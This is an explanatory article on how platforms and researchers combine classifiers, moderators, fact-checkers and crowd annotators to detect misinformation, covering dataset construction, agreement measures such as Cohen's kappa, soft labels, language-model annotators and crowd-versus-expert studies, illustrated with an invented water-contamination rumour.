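# Human-in-the-loop misinformation detection: how people label and flag false content, and what reviewing it does to them

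## Where people enter the detection of misinformation

Human-in-the-loop misinformation detection combines software and human judgement to find false or misleading content online. The software is usually a classifier, a model trained to estimate how likely an item is to be misinformation. The people may be paid or unpaid, expert or non-expert, and they do several jobs. *Combining human intelligence and machine learning for fact-checking* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) proposes a typical arrangement, in which artificial intelligence, crowds of non-experts and professional experts work on the same problem in turn. Large platforms run their own versions.

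Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whether or not the person who spreads it intends to deceive. Some researchers define it more narrowly. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, conducted in the winter of 2022–23, 43% of 150 academics chose the definition "false and misleading information", while 30% chose the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added. Bhattacharjee, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Disinformation in the Online Information Ecosystem*, also use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes and call deliberate falsehood "disinformation". The broad definition is more practical for detection because a post rarely contains evidence of its author's motives. TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* also uses the broad definition, on the grounds that the harm is the same regardless of intent.

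### One post through the loop

Suppose somebody posts a photograph of a glass of brown water with the caption "Lowfield tap water is contaminated and the company has known since Monday". Lowfield is an invented town, and the steps that follow combine those that Meta and TikTok describe.

Some people who see a post report it as false, which is called flagging, and others leave disbelieving comments. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, which covers the company's procedure outside the United States, lists both among the signals that help its technology pick out likely misinformation. Flags are an unreliable sign that a post is false, because people also flag things they merely dislike. They are also not the main way platforms find misinformation. TikTok reported that in the second half of 2025 it acted on the vast majority of the rule-breaking content it dealt with, of all kinds, without waiting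 for a user's report.

The classifier then gives the post a score, say 0.8. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a set-up in which one model makes the prediction and a separate system uses that score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. While the Lowfield post waits for review, the platform may show it lower in users' feeds. Meta orders the review queue by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A fast-spreading rumour about drinking water would probably rank near the top.

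The claim next goes to a reviewer, the general word for anyone who judges content in the loop. A content moderator is a reviewer who decides whether posts break a platform's rules, usually as paid work for a contractor. A fact-checker is one who investigates claims and publishes verdicts with evidence. On TikTok, the moderator goes first and searches a database of claims that fact-checkers have already dealt with. The Lowfield claim is not in it, so the moderator passes it to one of the 18 fact-checking organisations that work with TikTok. The fact-checker rings the water company, reads the latest test results, traces the photograph to another town three years earlier, and rates the claim false.

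When a post is rated "False", Meta adds a notice to it, warns anyone about to share it and sharply cuts its distribution. Software also looks for copies and near-copies and treats them the same way. It generally leaves alone posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change of wording can change whether the claim is true. Meta's 2022 page illustrates this with three images: a false headline about public health, a screenshot of the same headline, and an almost indistinguishable image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. People see the difference easily, but software misses the screenshot if its matching is too strict and takes down the accurate version if it is too loose.

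Finally, somebody stores the verdict with the post as a label, which developers use to train or test a classifier. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes this step for moderators, who produce training data with every decision by marking the policy that a post violates. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example specific to misinformation, in which lay people check the labels that a classifier has assigned and their corrections go back into the classifier.

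Researchers also use the same loop to build datasets. For *XFacta* (2025), a collection of real and false posts, a detector labelled 500 recent posts from popular accounts, 265 as fake and 235 as genuine, and generated an explanation for each label. People are meant to check the label and explanation before a post is added to the dataset. This saves labour, but reviewers see the detector's prediction before forming their own opinion.

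### Measuring a classifier

Developers split their labelled posts into training data, which the classifier learns from, and test data, which they hold back. They then compare the classifier's predictions on the test data with the labels people gave.

A classifier's precision is the share of the posts it marks as misinformation that really are misinformation. When precision is low, accurate posts lose their audience and reviewers waste time. Recall is the share of all misinformation that the classifier finds, so false posts go unnoticed when recall is low.

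Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when the target is rare. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a model that answers "no" all 36,524 times, although the right answer is "yes" 25 times. The model is 99.93% accurate but finds none of the 25. Misinformation is rare enough in most collections to cause the same problem. It is also rare enough that annotators who read posts at random spend most of their time on harmless ones. (An annotator is a person who assigns labels to build a dataset, whether as an expert, a volunteer or a crowd worker, which means a non-expert paid per task through an online platform.) *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, therefore used language models to sort the posts first. One model picked out 1,813 candidates and three others checked them. People then annotated 400 posts, half of them drawn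 from the candidates on which the models agreed. This saves annotators' time, but precision measured on such a sample does not carry over to the whole of Reddit, where false posts are much rarer.

### False is not the same as forbidden

The fact-checker has established that the Lowfield post is false, but it probably wouldn't break the rules on most platforms. Meta's written policy, *Misinformation*, reserves removal mainly for falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, such as a wrong election date. Meta leaves other falsehoods up, but often adds a notice and shows them to fewer people. Meta's stated reason is that people can tell what a ban on graphic violence covers and obey it even if they disagree, whereas a ban on all misinformation wouldn't tell them what to avoid posting, since they often believe the false things they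 post.

Meta removes some rumours that nobody has shown to be false, if they are impossible to trace and its expert partners think them likely to lead to violence. False statements can also go unrated, because Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* excludes opinion and politicians' speech from what the company asks fact-checkers to rate.

Fact-checkers insist that they only rate claims and that platforms decide what to do with the posts. TikTok's fact-checking partners assess whether a claim is true, false or unsubstantiated, and its moderators decide what happens to the video. In January 2025, amid accusations of censorship, Meta announced that it would drop its American fact-checking partners. Aaron Sharockman, executive director of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, replied that Meta had made the rules and taken every decision to remove or penalise a post, CBS News reported.

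A classifier trained on fact-checkers' verdicts learns something about falsehood, whereas one trained on removals learns one platform's rules as its moderators applied them at the time. When those rules change, the removal labels become wrong even if the facts stay the same.

### Why classifiers need people

A classifier does best on posts that resemble its training examples, but the subjects of misinformation keep changing. In the first year of the pandemic, Bhattacharjee and colleagues noted that detectors perform poorly on new topics and on domains other than the one they were trained on, such as politics. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a review of 248 papers, concluded that fully automated detection had limited efficacy and that researchers often tested it on data unlike what platforms handle.

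Those verdicts predate the current generation of models, so they are not a reliable description of 2026. Recent systems are built around a large language model that reads evidence from the web and may issue the verdict itself. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems have consistently outperformed the old ones in tests. People would keep writing the policies, training and testing the models, and making the hardest decisions. However, the gains Meta reports are in scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, where much of the evidence is in the content or the account. For example, a shop's address and prices can show that it is fake.

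Whether the Lowfield caption is true depends on a test result in somebody's office, which no reader can get from the caption itself. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) showed how common this problem is. One of its examples is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the fact-check, no source stated that vaccine production would spare sharks, because nobody had had a reason to write that. The fact-checkers instead worked out that people making the claim assumed the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and refuted that assumption.

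Glockner and colleagues examined 100 false claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They excluded 25 that text-based systems could not handle, such as those involving doctored images. Of the other 75, fact-checkers had refuted only 20, about 27%, with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 cases, the refutation depended on knowing what the claim was based on, such as a misread law or a satirical article. The automated systems of the time used only the wording of the claim, so they could not find this out. A current model that can search the web may well trace the source itself, which weakens this argument for human involvement. But a search finds only what someone has published, and in the first hours of a rumour that may be nothing.

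Once a fact-check is published, new copies of the post are easy to classify because the evidence already exists. Such later evidence can also inflate classifiers' accuracy in tests. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) took AVeriTeC, a standard set of real claims with verdicts and web evidence, and worked out which pages had existed when each claim appeared. Accuracy was 78.2% with only those pages and 84.4% when later pages were included. They attribute about half of the gain to hindsight and the rest to having more to read. On a second set of claims, where few of the pages were later than the claim, the difference was negligible. The size of the effect therefore depends on the test, but a platform never has the later pages when a rumour starts.

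Labels can also become outdated. Facebook used to treat the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as false and removed posts that made it. In May 2021 it began allowing them, because the possibility of a laboratory leak had started to attract serious attention. Lu and Setiawan remark that only what people could know about the claim had changed. A classifier trained on the earlier labels would have kept marking such posts as false until somebody corrected its data. Similarly, if a main bursts in Lowfield next spring and the water does turn brown, the stored label could count against residents who are telling the truth.

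### Who the people are

He et al. reviewed 88 papers on the crowd, by which they mean ordinary social media users rather than fact-checkers, journalists or organisations. They divide the crowd's work into three roles. Annotators identify misinformation, evaluators judge how well corrections work, and creators write the corrections. In Lowfield, the users who flagged the post were annotators, and a neighbour who replied with a link to the test results was a creator. If researchers later asked people whether that reply was convincing, those people would be evaluators. Annotators matter most for training a classifier, because their judgements can be used directly as labels.

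The division is useful, but its categories overlap. The survey classifies Community Notes as annotation. In this system on X, contributors propose and rate notes that add context to posts, so they are creating corrections and evaluating them. The survey's literature search dates from September 2022, too early to cover language models taking on any of these roles.

There are far fewer professional fact-checkers than crowd contributors, and their number is falling. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Meta has begun testing its own version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the board that Meta funds to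 review its moderation decisions objected, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

Reviewers have to look at a great many posts. Meta's *How review teams work* describes each moderator working through an assigned queue, one item after another. This work can harm reviewers in two ways. First, it can cause distress, including symptoms of trauma, though most of the research concerns moderators of graphic or mixed content and applies only partly to people who review false claims that aren't graphic. Second, it can change what reviewers believe. People tend to judge a claim more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and reviewers may see the same falsehood many times in a week. If their beliefs do shift, this can bias their labels and, in turn, the classifier that learns from them.

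## How annotators produce the labels that classifiers learn from

Anyone building a dataset must first decide where its claims will come from. Researchers have done this differently for three widely used datasets. LIAR uses verdicts that fact-checkers had already published. For FEVER, researchers paid people to invent claims and check them, and for AVeriTeC, they paid people to gather evidence on real claims. The datasets date from 2017 to 2023, and the first classifier scores on them are now outdated, but dataset builders still face the same choices.

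### Where the claims come from

The cheapest way to label statements is to copy verdicts that fact-checkers have already published. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, most of them made between 2007 and 2016. Each carries a PolitiFact editor's verdict on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Wang got professional judgements without hiring annotators, but only on statements that PolitiFact had chosen to check. Wang's classifiers were given none of the editors' evidence. The best one predicted the correct label 27.4% of the time from the statement and details such as the speaker's party, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common label. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) lists 34.5% as the best later result from the text alone.

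A dataset can be larger when people are paid to write the claims. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered them, for example by negating them, swapping one name for another or making them more specific. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info".

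However, nobody had ever spread these claims, and they can all be checked against a single reference work. In trials, most writers also struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", which could teach a classifier to treat that word as a sign of falsehood. The team redesigned the interface to highlight and discourage such negations.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and produced a dataset of 4,568 newly annotated real claims from 50 organisations. One annotator extracted the claim from the article and added missing context, such as the country in "we have 21 million unemployed". Another broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A third, who saw the questions and answers but not the article, also chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the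 work, and if the verdicts differed again, the team dropped the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed the second round. Paying the crowd workers cost €40,835, or roughly €9 for each claim kept.

Even this care doesn't produce a representative sample, because journalists mostly pick doubtful claims to check. In the part of AVeriTeC that developers use to tune their systems, 61% of claims are labelled "refuted", so a system that always gave that answer would be 61% accurate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists an accuracy of 53.2% for the language model GPT-4o without evidence, which is worse than always answering "refuted", and 75.2% for the best system it compares.

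### Guidelines, scales and training

Annotators need rules for doubtful cases. Thorne and colleagues told theirs to judge a claim only by the sentences they had selected, not by their own knowledge. For example, the right label for the claim that Shakira is Canadian was "not enough info". Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, but that doesn't refute the claim, because people can hold two citizenships.

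*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that the rules don't cover. The known falsehood was that mosques stayed open during the COVID-19 lockdown while churches had to close, and the annotator must decide whether a post that mentions only the closed churches repeats it. The answer depends on which half of the claim was false, and annotators who don't know may reasonably give different labels.

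The guidelines also determine which labels annotators can choose from. Schlichtkrull and colleagues added a fourth label to FEVER's three, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", partly for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Without it, annotators would have had to call such claims either supported or refuted. But having more labels gives annotators more ways to disagree.

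Training varies with the workforce. FEVER's 50 annotators were native speakers of American English who learned the task from the researchers or experienced colleagues. Crowd workers are usually screened and given instructions. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 workers to label posts about the 2024 American election, accepting only people with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Before the researchers imposed such criteria, workers had often marked every answer true or every answer false.

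### Measuring agreement

Most projects give at least some items to several people. How often those people choose the same label is called inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators match, but two people can match often by luck, especially if both nearly always give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

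Suppose two annotators label 100 posts about Lowfield's water. Both say "false" on 6 posts and "not false" on 86, and each says "false" on 4 posts that the other labels "not false". They agree on 92 posts, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.92. Each annotator uses "false" 10 times and "not false" 90 times. By chance, both would say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the posts and "not false" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56.

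The 92% agreement looks good only because false posts are rare. Nearly all the matches are on harmless posts, and the annotators agreed on 6 of the 14 posts that at least one of them called false. If each had called half the collection false and they had still differed on 8 posts, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two annotators checked 240 machine-written texts about bushfires for overstatements of legal status. They agreed on 90.8% of the texts, but kappa was 0.558. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was wider when election workers in a study by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues looked for satire. Pairs agreed on 92% of posts, with an average kappa of 0.16.

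Kappa becomes erratic when a label is very rare. If two annotators each labeled one of 100 posts false, but chose different posts, they would agree on 98 and kappa would be just below zero. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) warns that such a negative value reflects the shortage of positive cases, not real disagreement.

A low kappa can also mean that the question asks for too fine a distinction. For *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), computer science students judged whether 385 machine-written texts kept an intended false premise and whether they followed an intended type of misinformation. Average kappa between pairs of students was only 0.25 and 0.27, although all of them had experience with language processing.

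Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar to kappa but can handle more than two annotators. Readers can interpret them in much the same way, but published figures often measure different things, as the three datasets show.

| Dataset | Labels | Agreement | Who agreed with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Six steps of truthfulness | Cohen's kappa 0.82 | Wang's check of a sample of reports, with PolitiFact's own analysis |
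| FEVER | Supported, refuted, not enough info | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 | Five annotators on each of 7,506 claims |
| AVeriTeC | The same three, plus conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Free-marginal kappa 0.62; Fleiss' kappa 0.50 | Two sets of annotators on 100 claims |

LIAR's figure is the highest, but it comes from people who read a finished argument and decided whether to accept it, which is much easier than reaching the same verdict independently. FEVER's is the only figure from people who had to find the evidence without a fact-checker's article to follow, and they only had to search Wikipedia.

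AVeriTeC's two agreement figures describe the same 100 claims. Free-marginal kappa assumes that chance would spread labels evenly, so with four labels it sets chance agreement at 25%. A value of 0.62 means that the annotators matched on about 71% of claims. Fleiss' kappa uses the labels' actual frequencies, and because "refuted" is so common, chance agreement rises to about 42%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer free-marginal kappa for unbalanced data, but it removes much of the correction needed when some labels are rare. In the Lowfield example, it would give 0.84 instead of 0.56.

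### Turning several labels into one

When annotators disagree, a team can have them discuss the item. For *RAEGNet* (2026), five annotators rated how harmful news items were and discussed as a group any item whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart. Fewer than 1.5% of items in each dataset met that threshold. Discussion takes more work when disagreement is common, so many teams calculate a final label from the individual ones instead.

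Projects usually combine annotators' labels by majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes, for instance because they share a political outlook. A vote also discards information about disagreement, since a post that splits annotators two to one gets the same label as one on which all three agree.

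Another approach gives more weight to reliable annotators. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to estimate reliability. One is to compare each annotator's labels with trusted answers. If no such answers exist, a method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together. It starts from a rough guess at the labels, works out how often each annotator departs from them, uses those error rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Platforms face a similar problem when they decide whose flags to trust.

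Soft labels preserve disagreement between annotators by training the classifier on a probability instead of a single verdict. If two of three annotators called a post false, for example, its label is a 0.67 probability of being false. The idea is that a post that divides careful people is probably ambiguous, so the classifier should learn to give it an intermediate probability. But annotators can also disagree because one of them misread the post.

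EffiARA, which Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines soft labels with reliability weights. Six student volunteers read posts from X, each paired with a known falsehood about the war in Ukraine. They decided whether the post repeated the falsehood, debunked it or did neither, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A third of the pairs went to two students. After a two-week break, each student also relabelled half of the pairs that only they had seen. The final dataset had 2,096 pairs.

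The researchers merged "debunk" with "other" for the experiments, leaving two labels. They then converted confidence scores of 5, 3 and 1 into probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for the chosen label. If one student chooses "misinformation" with confidence 5 and another chooses "other" with confidence 3, their probabilities of misinformation are 1 and 0.25, and the plain average is 0.625. EffiARA shifts this average towards the more reliable student and gives that student's labels more influence during training.

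Each reliability score combines how well a student agreed with the others and how well they agreed with their own earlier labels. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.59 between students and 0.71 between a student's first and second attempts, so students often changed their minds. The student who agreed most with the others agreed least with their own earlier labels.

The team then trained two small language models. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

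| Training labels | TwHIN-BERT-large | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| One firm label per pair | 0.699 | 0.738 |
| Soft labels, no reliability weights | 0.691 | 0.730 |
| Soft labels with reliability weights | 0.740 | 0.756 |

The researchers conclude that keeping disagreement can make a classifier worse if nobody accounts for annotators' mistakes. The results are consistent with this, but the drop is only 0.008 for each model, well within the variation between test rounds. Adding weights produced a larger gain, and the improvement over firm labels was statistically significant for TwHIN-BERT (p = 0.008) but not for Llama (p = 0.675). Even the TwHIN-BERT result calls for caution. The students' combined reliability scores ran only from 0.96 to 1.04, so the weights changed little, and each test round contained about 16 examples of misinformation. The test also used only pairs on which two students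 had agreed with reasonable confidence, which left out the ambiguous posts that soft labels should help with most.

Soft labels more clearly improved calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Even without weights, they cut the average calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071 for TwHIN-BERT and from 0.116 to 0.093 for Llama. Calibration matters to a platform that uses the confidence score to decide which posts people review.

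Reliability scores can also guide staffing. Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues report that replacing one low-scoring annotator with a high-scoring one raised average alpha from 0.396 to 0.465 in a project on how Chinese news frames events. Higher agreement usually suggests better labels, but it doesn't prove that the replaced annotator was wrong, because if most of a team believes a popular rumour, the one member who knows it is false will look unreliable.

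### How bad labels reach the classifier

A classifier can often tolerate random mistakes in its training data, but it learns consistent mistakes as if they were rules. PolitiFact also rates whether politicians have changed their positions, and Wang merged those ratings into LIAR's truth scale. This may have introduced consistent mistakes, because a "full flop" became "false" even though a politician can reverse a position without saying anything untrue.

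Errors in test data cause a different problem, because they lower a classifier's score when it is right and raise it when it repeats the annotators' mistakes. When Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 FEVER examples, only 4 had the wrong label, although others had inadequate evidence. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a newer way to look for such errors, in which three language models flag labels and evidence that seem wrong. It then tests the same models as fact-checkers on the cleaned data. This is circular, because an error shared by all three models may be added to the data used to judge them.

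Annotators' politics can also produce consistent differences in their labels, as can any shift in their beliefs during the work. In the election study, more conservative workers marked slightly more posts as hate speech and slightly fewer as speculation. Only 3 of the 34 workers were Republicans, so a majority vote could not balance the parties.

Labels can also become outdated, as Facebook's reversal on the laboratory-leak claim showed. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) had 122 statements with expert verdicts, dating from 2008 to 2022, but kept only the 70 from 2022, partly because the older verdicts might no longer hold. Discarding old examples avoids outdated labels but leaves classifiers fewer examples to learn from. Storing the date of each verdict keeps those examples and lets developers find and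 recheck labels when the facts change.

A classifier can learn shortcuts even when every label is correct. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* describes a COVID-19 dataset that took its fake posts from fact-checking websites and its real ones from verified Twitter accounts. A classifier could separate them by learning how official accounts write. *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021) describes a collection that took its fake news from outlets such as InfoWars and The Onion and its real news from outlets such as CNN and The Guardian. A classifier could score well on this collection by recognising house style, then fail on a false story written in the style of a newspaper. LIAR leaks labels more directly, because its record of each speaker's past ratings includes the statement being tested. For a speaker with one false statement,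 the record reveals the label, so Wang warns users to subtract the current statement first.

Researchers can reduce these shortcuts by drawing true and false examples from the same places and testing on sources the classifier has never seen. AVeriTeC separated its data by date and limited annotators' searches to pages older than the claim. Even so, about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already covered the same claim.

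### Language models as annotators

Language models now do some of this labelling, mainly because they cost less. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues gave six models the same 1,000 election posts and definitions they gave their crowd workers. Labelling all the posts once cost between $0.05 and $8.97 with a model, compared with an estimated $130 and nearly eight hours for a single worker.

Models do well when they are given the evidence. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether sentences in news summaries matched the original article, and it agreed with the human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two people had independently labelled a subset of 269 sentences and agreed on 87%, with a kappa of 0.67. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers resolved those people's disagreements before using the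 labels to test it. The task is also easier than judging a rumour, because the article supplies all the facts the annotator needs.

The effect of using a model also depends greatly on which annotators it replaces. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of general text annotation, agreement between models and the original human annotators closely tracked agreement among those annotators, falling on the same difficult tasks. Crowd workers agreed with the original annotators less than the models did.

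On the election posts, individual models agreed with the crowd's majority label more for conspiracy content (kappa of 0.56 to 0.62) than for speculation (0.26 to 0.37). The models also agreed with one another more than the workers did. Average kappa between pairs was 0.75 for models and 0.43 for workers on conspiracy, and 0.58 for models and 0.21 for workers on speculation. However, the models may share mistakes because they learned from similar text. The categories describe the kind of content, not whether it is true. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025.

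Costabile and colleagues tested whether small language models could judge if statements were true. They gave the models the demographic profiles of people from an earlier crowd experiment, and ten of these simulated people rated each of the 70 statements from 2022. When all ratings were reduced to true or false, the crowd built on Llama 3.1 matched expert verdicts on 67 statements and the human crowd on 62. Crowds built on two other models matched on 62 and 63. On the full six-step scale, the Llama crowd matched the experts on 41 statements and the human crowd on 33.

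However, the simulated crowds chose from web pages that the human participants had found, and were given summaries written by GPT-4o, a larger model. Llama 3.1's training data runs to December 2023, so it may include the published fact-checks. The experiment therefore supports using models to judge evidence that people have gathered, but offers less support for using them on a new rumour for which nobody has gathered any.

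Models also have biases. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) notes earlier findings that some models tend to choose whichever label comes first in their instructions, and that performance depends on how subjective the task is. Developers can check for bias towards the first label by reordering the labels and running the same posts again. Adding more models won't necessarily correct a bias they share, just as adding annotators doesn't correct for a shared belief.

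When models do the labelling, missed misinformation is a particular risk. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) compared three models with human labels on 50 TikTok items about breast cancer. Agreement was respectable for this kind of task, with kappa between 0.64 and 0.75. One model was right every time it marked an item as misinformation, but it found only 68% of the items that people had marked, and another found 63%. Fifty items are too few for precise error rates, but a classifier trained on labels like these would learn to treat many false health claims as harmless. Developers would not notice the problem if they also tested the classifier on the model's labels, so they still need a sample that people have labelled independently.

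## How closely lay judgements match those of fact-checkers

Crowd workers are cheaper and far more numerous than fact-checkers, so dataset builders and platforms would like to rely on them more. One crowd worker's judgement is a poor substitute for a fact-checker's, but the average of ten or twenty may be a good one. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers chose different stories, workers and standards of comparison.

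### What averaging can remove

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers’ Misinformation Judgments*, treat a judgement as the sum of three parts:

judgement = truth + group offset + rater noise

Truth is the rating an article deserves. The group offset is the gap between that rating and the average that a whole group, such as liberal crowd workers, would give. Rater noise is one person's departure from the group's average, perhaps because they are tired or distracted. As with majority votes, averaging reduces independent noise but leaves the shared offset:

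expected squared error = offset² + noise variance / number of raters

Suppose residents rate the Lowfield caption from 1 (not misleading) to 7 (false). The correct rating is 7, but residents distrust the water company and would give it 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error is 4 + 4 = 8 for one resident, 4.25 for the average of 16 and 4.04 for the average of 100. It never falls below 4, because averaging doesn't reduce the residents' shared offset of 2 points. A fact-checker with an offset of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected squared error of 1.25, which no average of these residents' ratings can match. If the residents' offset were also 0.5, the average of 16 would have an expected squared error of 0.5, lower than the fact-checker's.

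Political balance helps when the two sides err in opposite directions, but not when they share a mistake. In the classic example of crowd accuracy, the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average guess in a country fair contest to judge an ox's weight was only a pound out. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, point out that people design false stories to fool readers, whereas an ox has no reason to hide its weight. A story that fools readers pushes many of their judgements in the same wrong direction.

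### Two experiments with different answers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read the headline and opening of 20 of 207 news articles and answered seven questions about the accuracy of each. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's web address. The articles came from Facebook, whose software had flagged them as possibly needing a fact-check. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, spending up to half an hour on each.

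The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three chose the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", for 49.3% of articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. The correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings averaged 0.62, where 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. For political articles it was 0.56. The researchers therefore asked whether a crowd agreed with fact-checkers as closely as fact-checkers agreed with one another.

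By one study's measure, small groups of laypeople agreed with fact-checkers about as closely as fact-checkers agreed with one another. When participants saw the publisher, the average of eight politically balanced ratings correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly below the 0.62 average correlation between fact-checkers. With 22 ratings the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62. Individual participants still often misjudged headlines. When articles that fact-checkers had mostly rated true were paired with articles they had not, a crowd of 26 gave the true article the higher rating in 86% of pairs. This figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and at most 78% for the rest.

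Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, had less success with newly published stories. Each day they took the most popular recent article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and those with no clear leaning. About 90 Americans and a panel of fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The study collected 12,883 lay judgements on 135 articles and treated the answer most fact-checkers chose as correct.

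Sanderson and Tucker report that, in a study they worked on, a single fact-checker matched the most common answer among the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds chosen at random or balanced by ideology matched it less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine-learning models that took the crowd's answers as input reached 68% at best, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles. The fact-checkers only did research online, so the gap might have been wider if they had also telephoned sources.

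### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. Averaging reduces noise, so anyone's ratings will tend to correlate better with the average of three fact-checkers than with the ratings of one. If the ratings of four fact-checkers all had a correlation of 0.62 with one another, each one's correlation with the average of the other three would be about 0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72, which is higher than the 0.66 for the crowd of 22. Resnick and colleagues similarly concluded from the original study's appendix that the crowd did slightly worse than one fact-checker on a like-for-like comparison.

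Chance could explain some of the rest. Resnick and colleagues calculate that, on 135 articles, a crowd with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score between 57% and 73%.

The tasks also differed in three ways that Sanderson and Tucker think are important. Their team used only low-quality sites, while Facebook's selection included mainstream news. Their participants read whole articles instead of headlines. Their articles were also new, while many of Facebook's were months or years old, so journalists had had time to establish the facts.

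Resnick and colleagues tested some of these explanations by collecting new ratings of 368 articles from both experiments. For each article and each version of the task, they recruited 54 crowd workers, divided equally between liberals, moderates and conservatives. In one version, workers only read the article. In another, they also searched for evidence, and in a third they reviewed links that the searchers had found. Four journalists rated the same articles. The researchers measured how well the average rating from a group of workers, or from one to three journalists, predicted the ratings of a journalist outside the group.

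| What workers did before rating | Workers needed to match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Read it and searched for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Read it and reviewed others' links | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

Workers who reviewed shared links agreed with one another more than workers who did their own searches, and liberals and conservatives differed least when they reviewed shared links. But a large group of searchers predicted the journalists' ratings better, probably because workers who read the same links made some of the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

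The benefit of searching may be smaller than it appears in the table. Only 622 of the 2,185 people assigned to the search version completed and passed the entry test, compared with 623 of 1,530 for the reading version, so the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with. Facebook funded the study.

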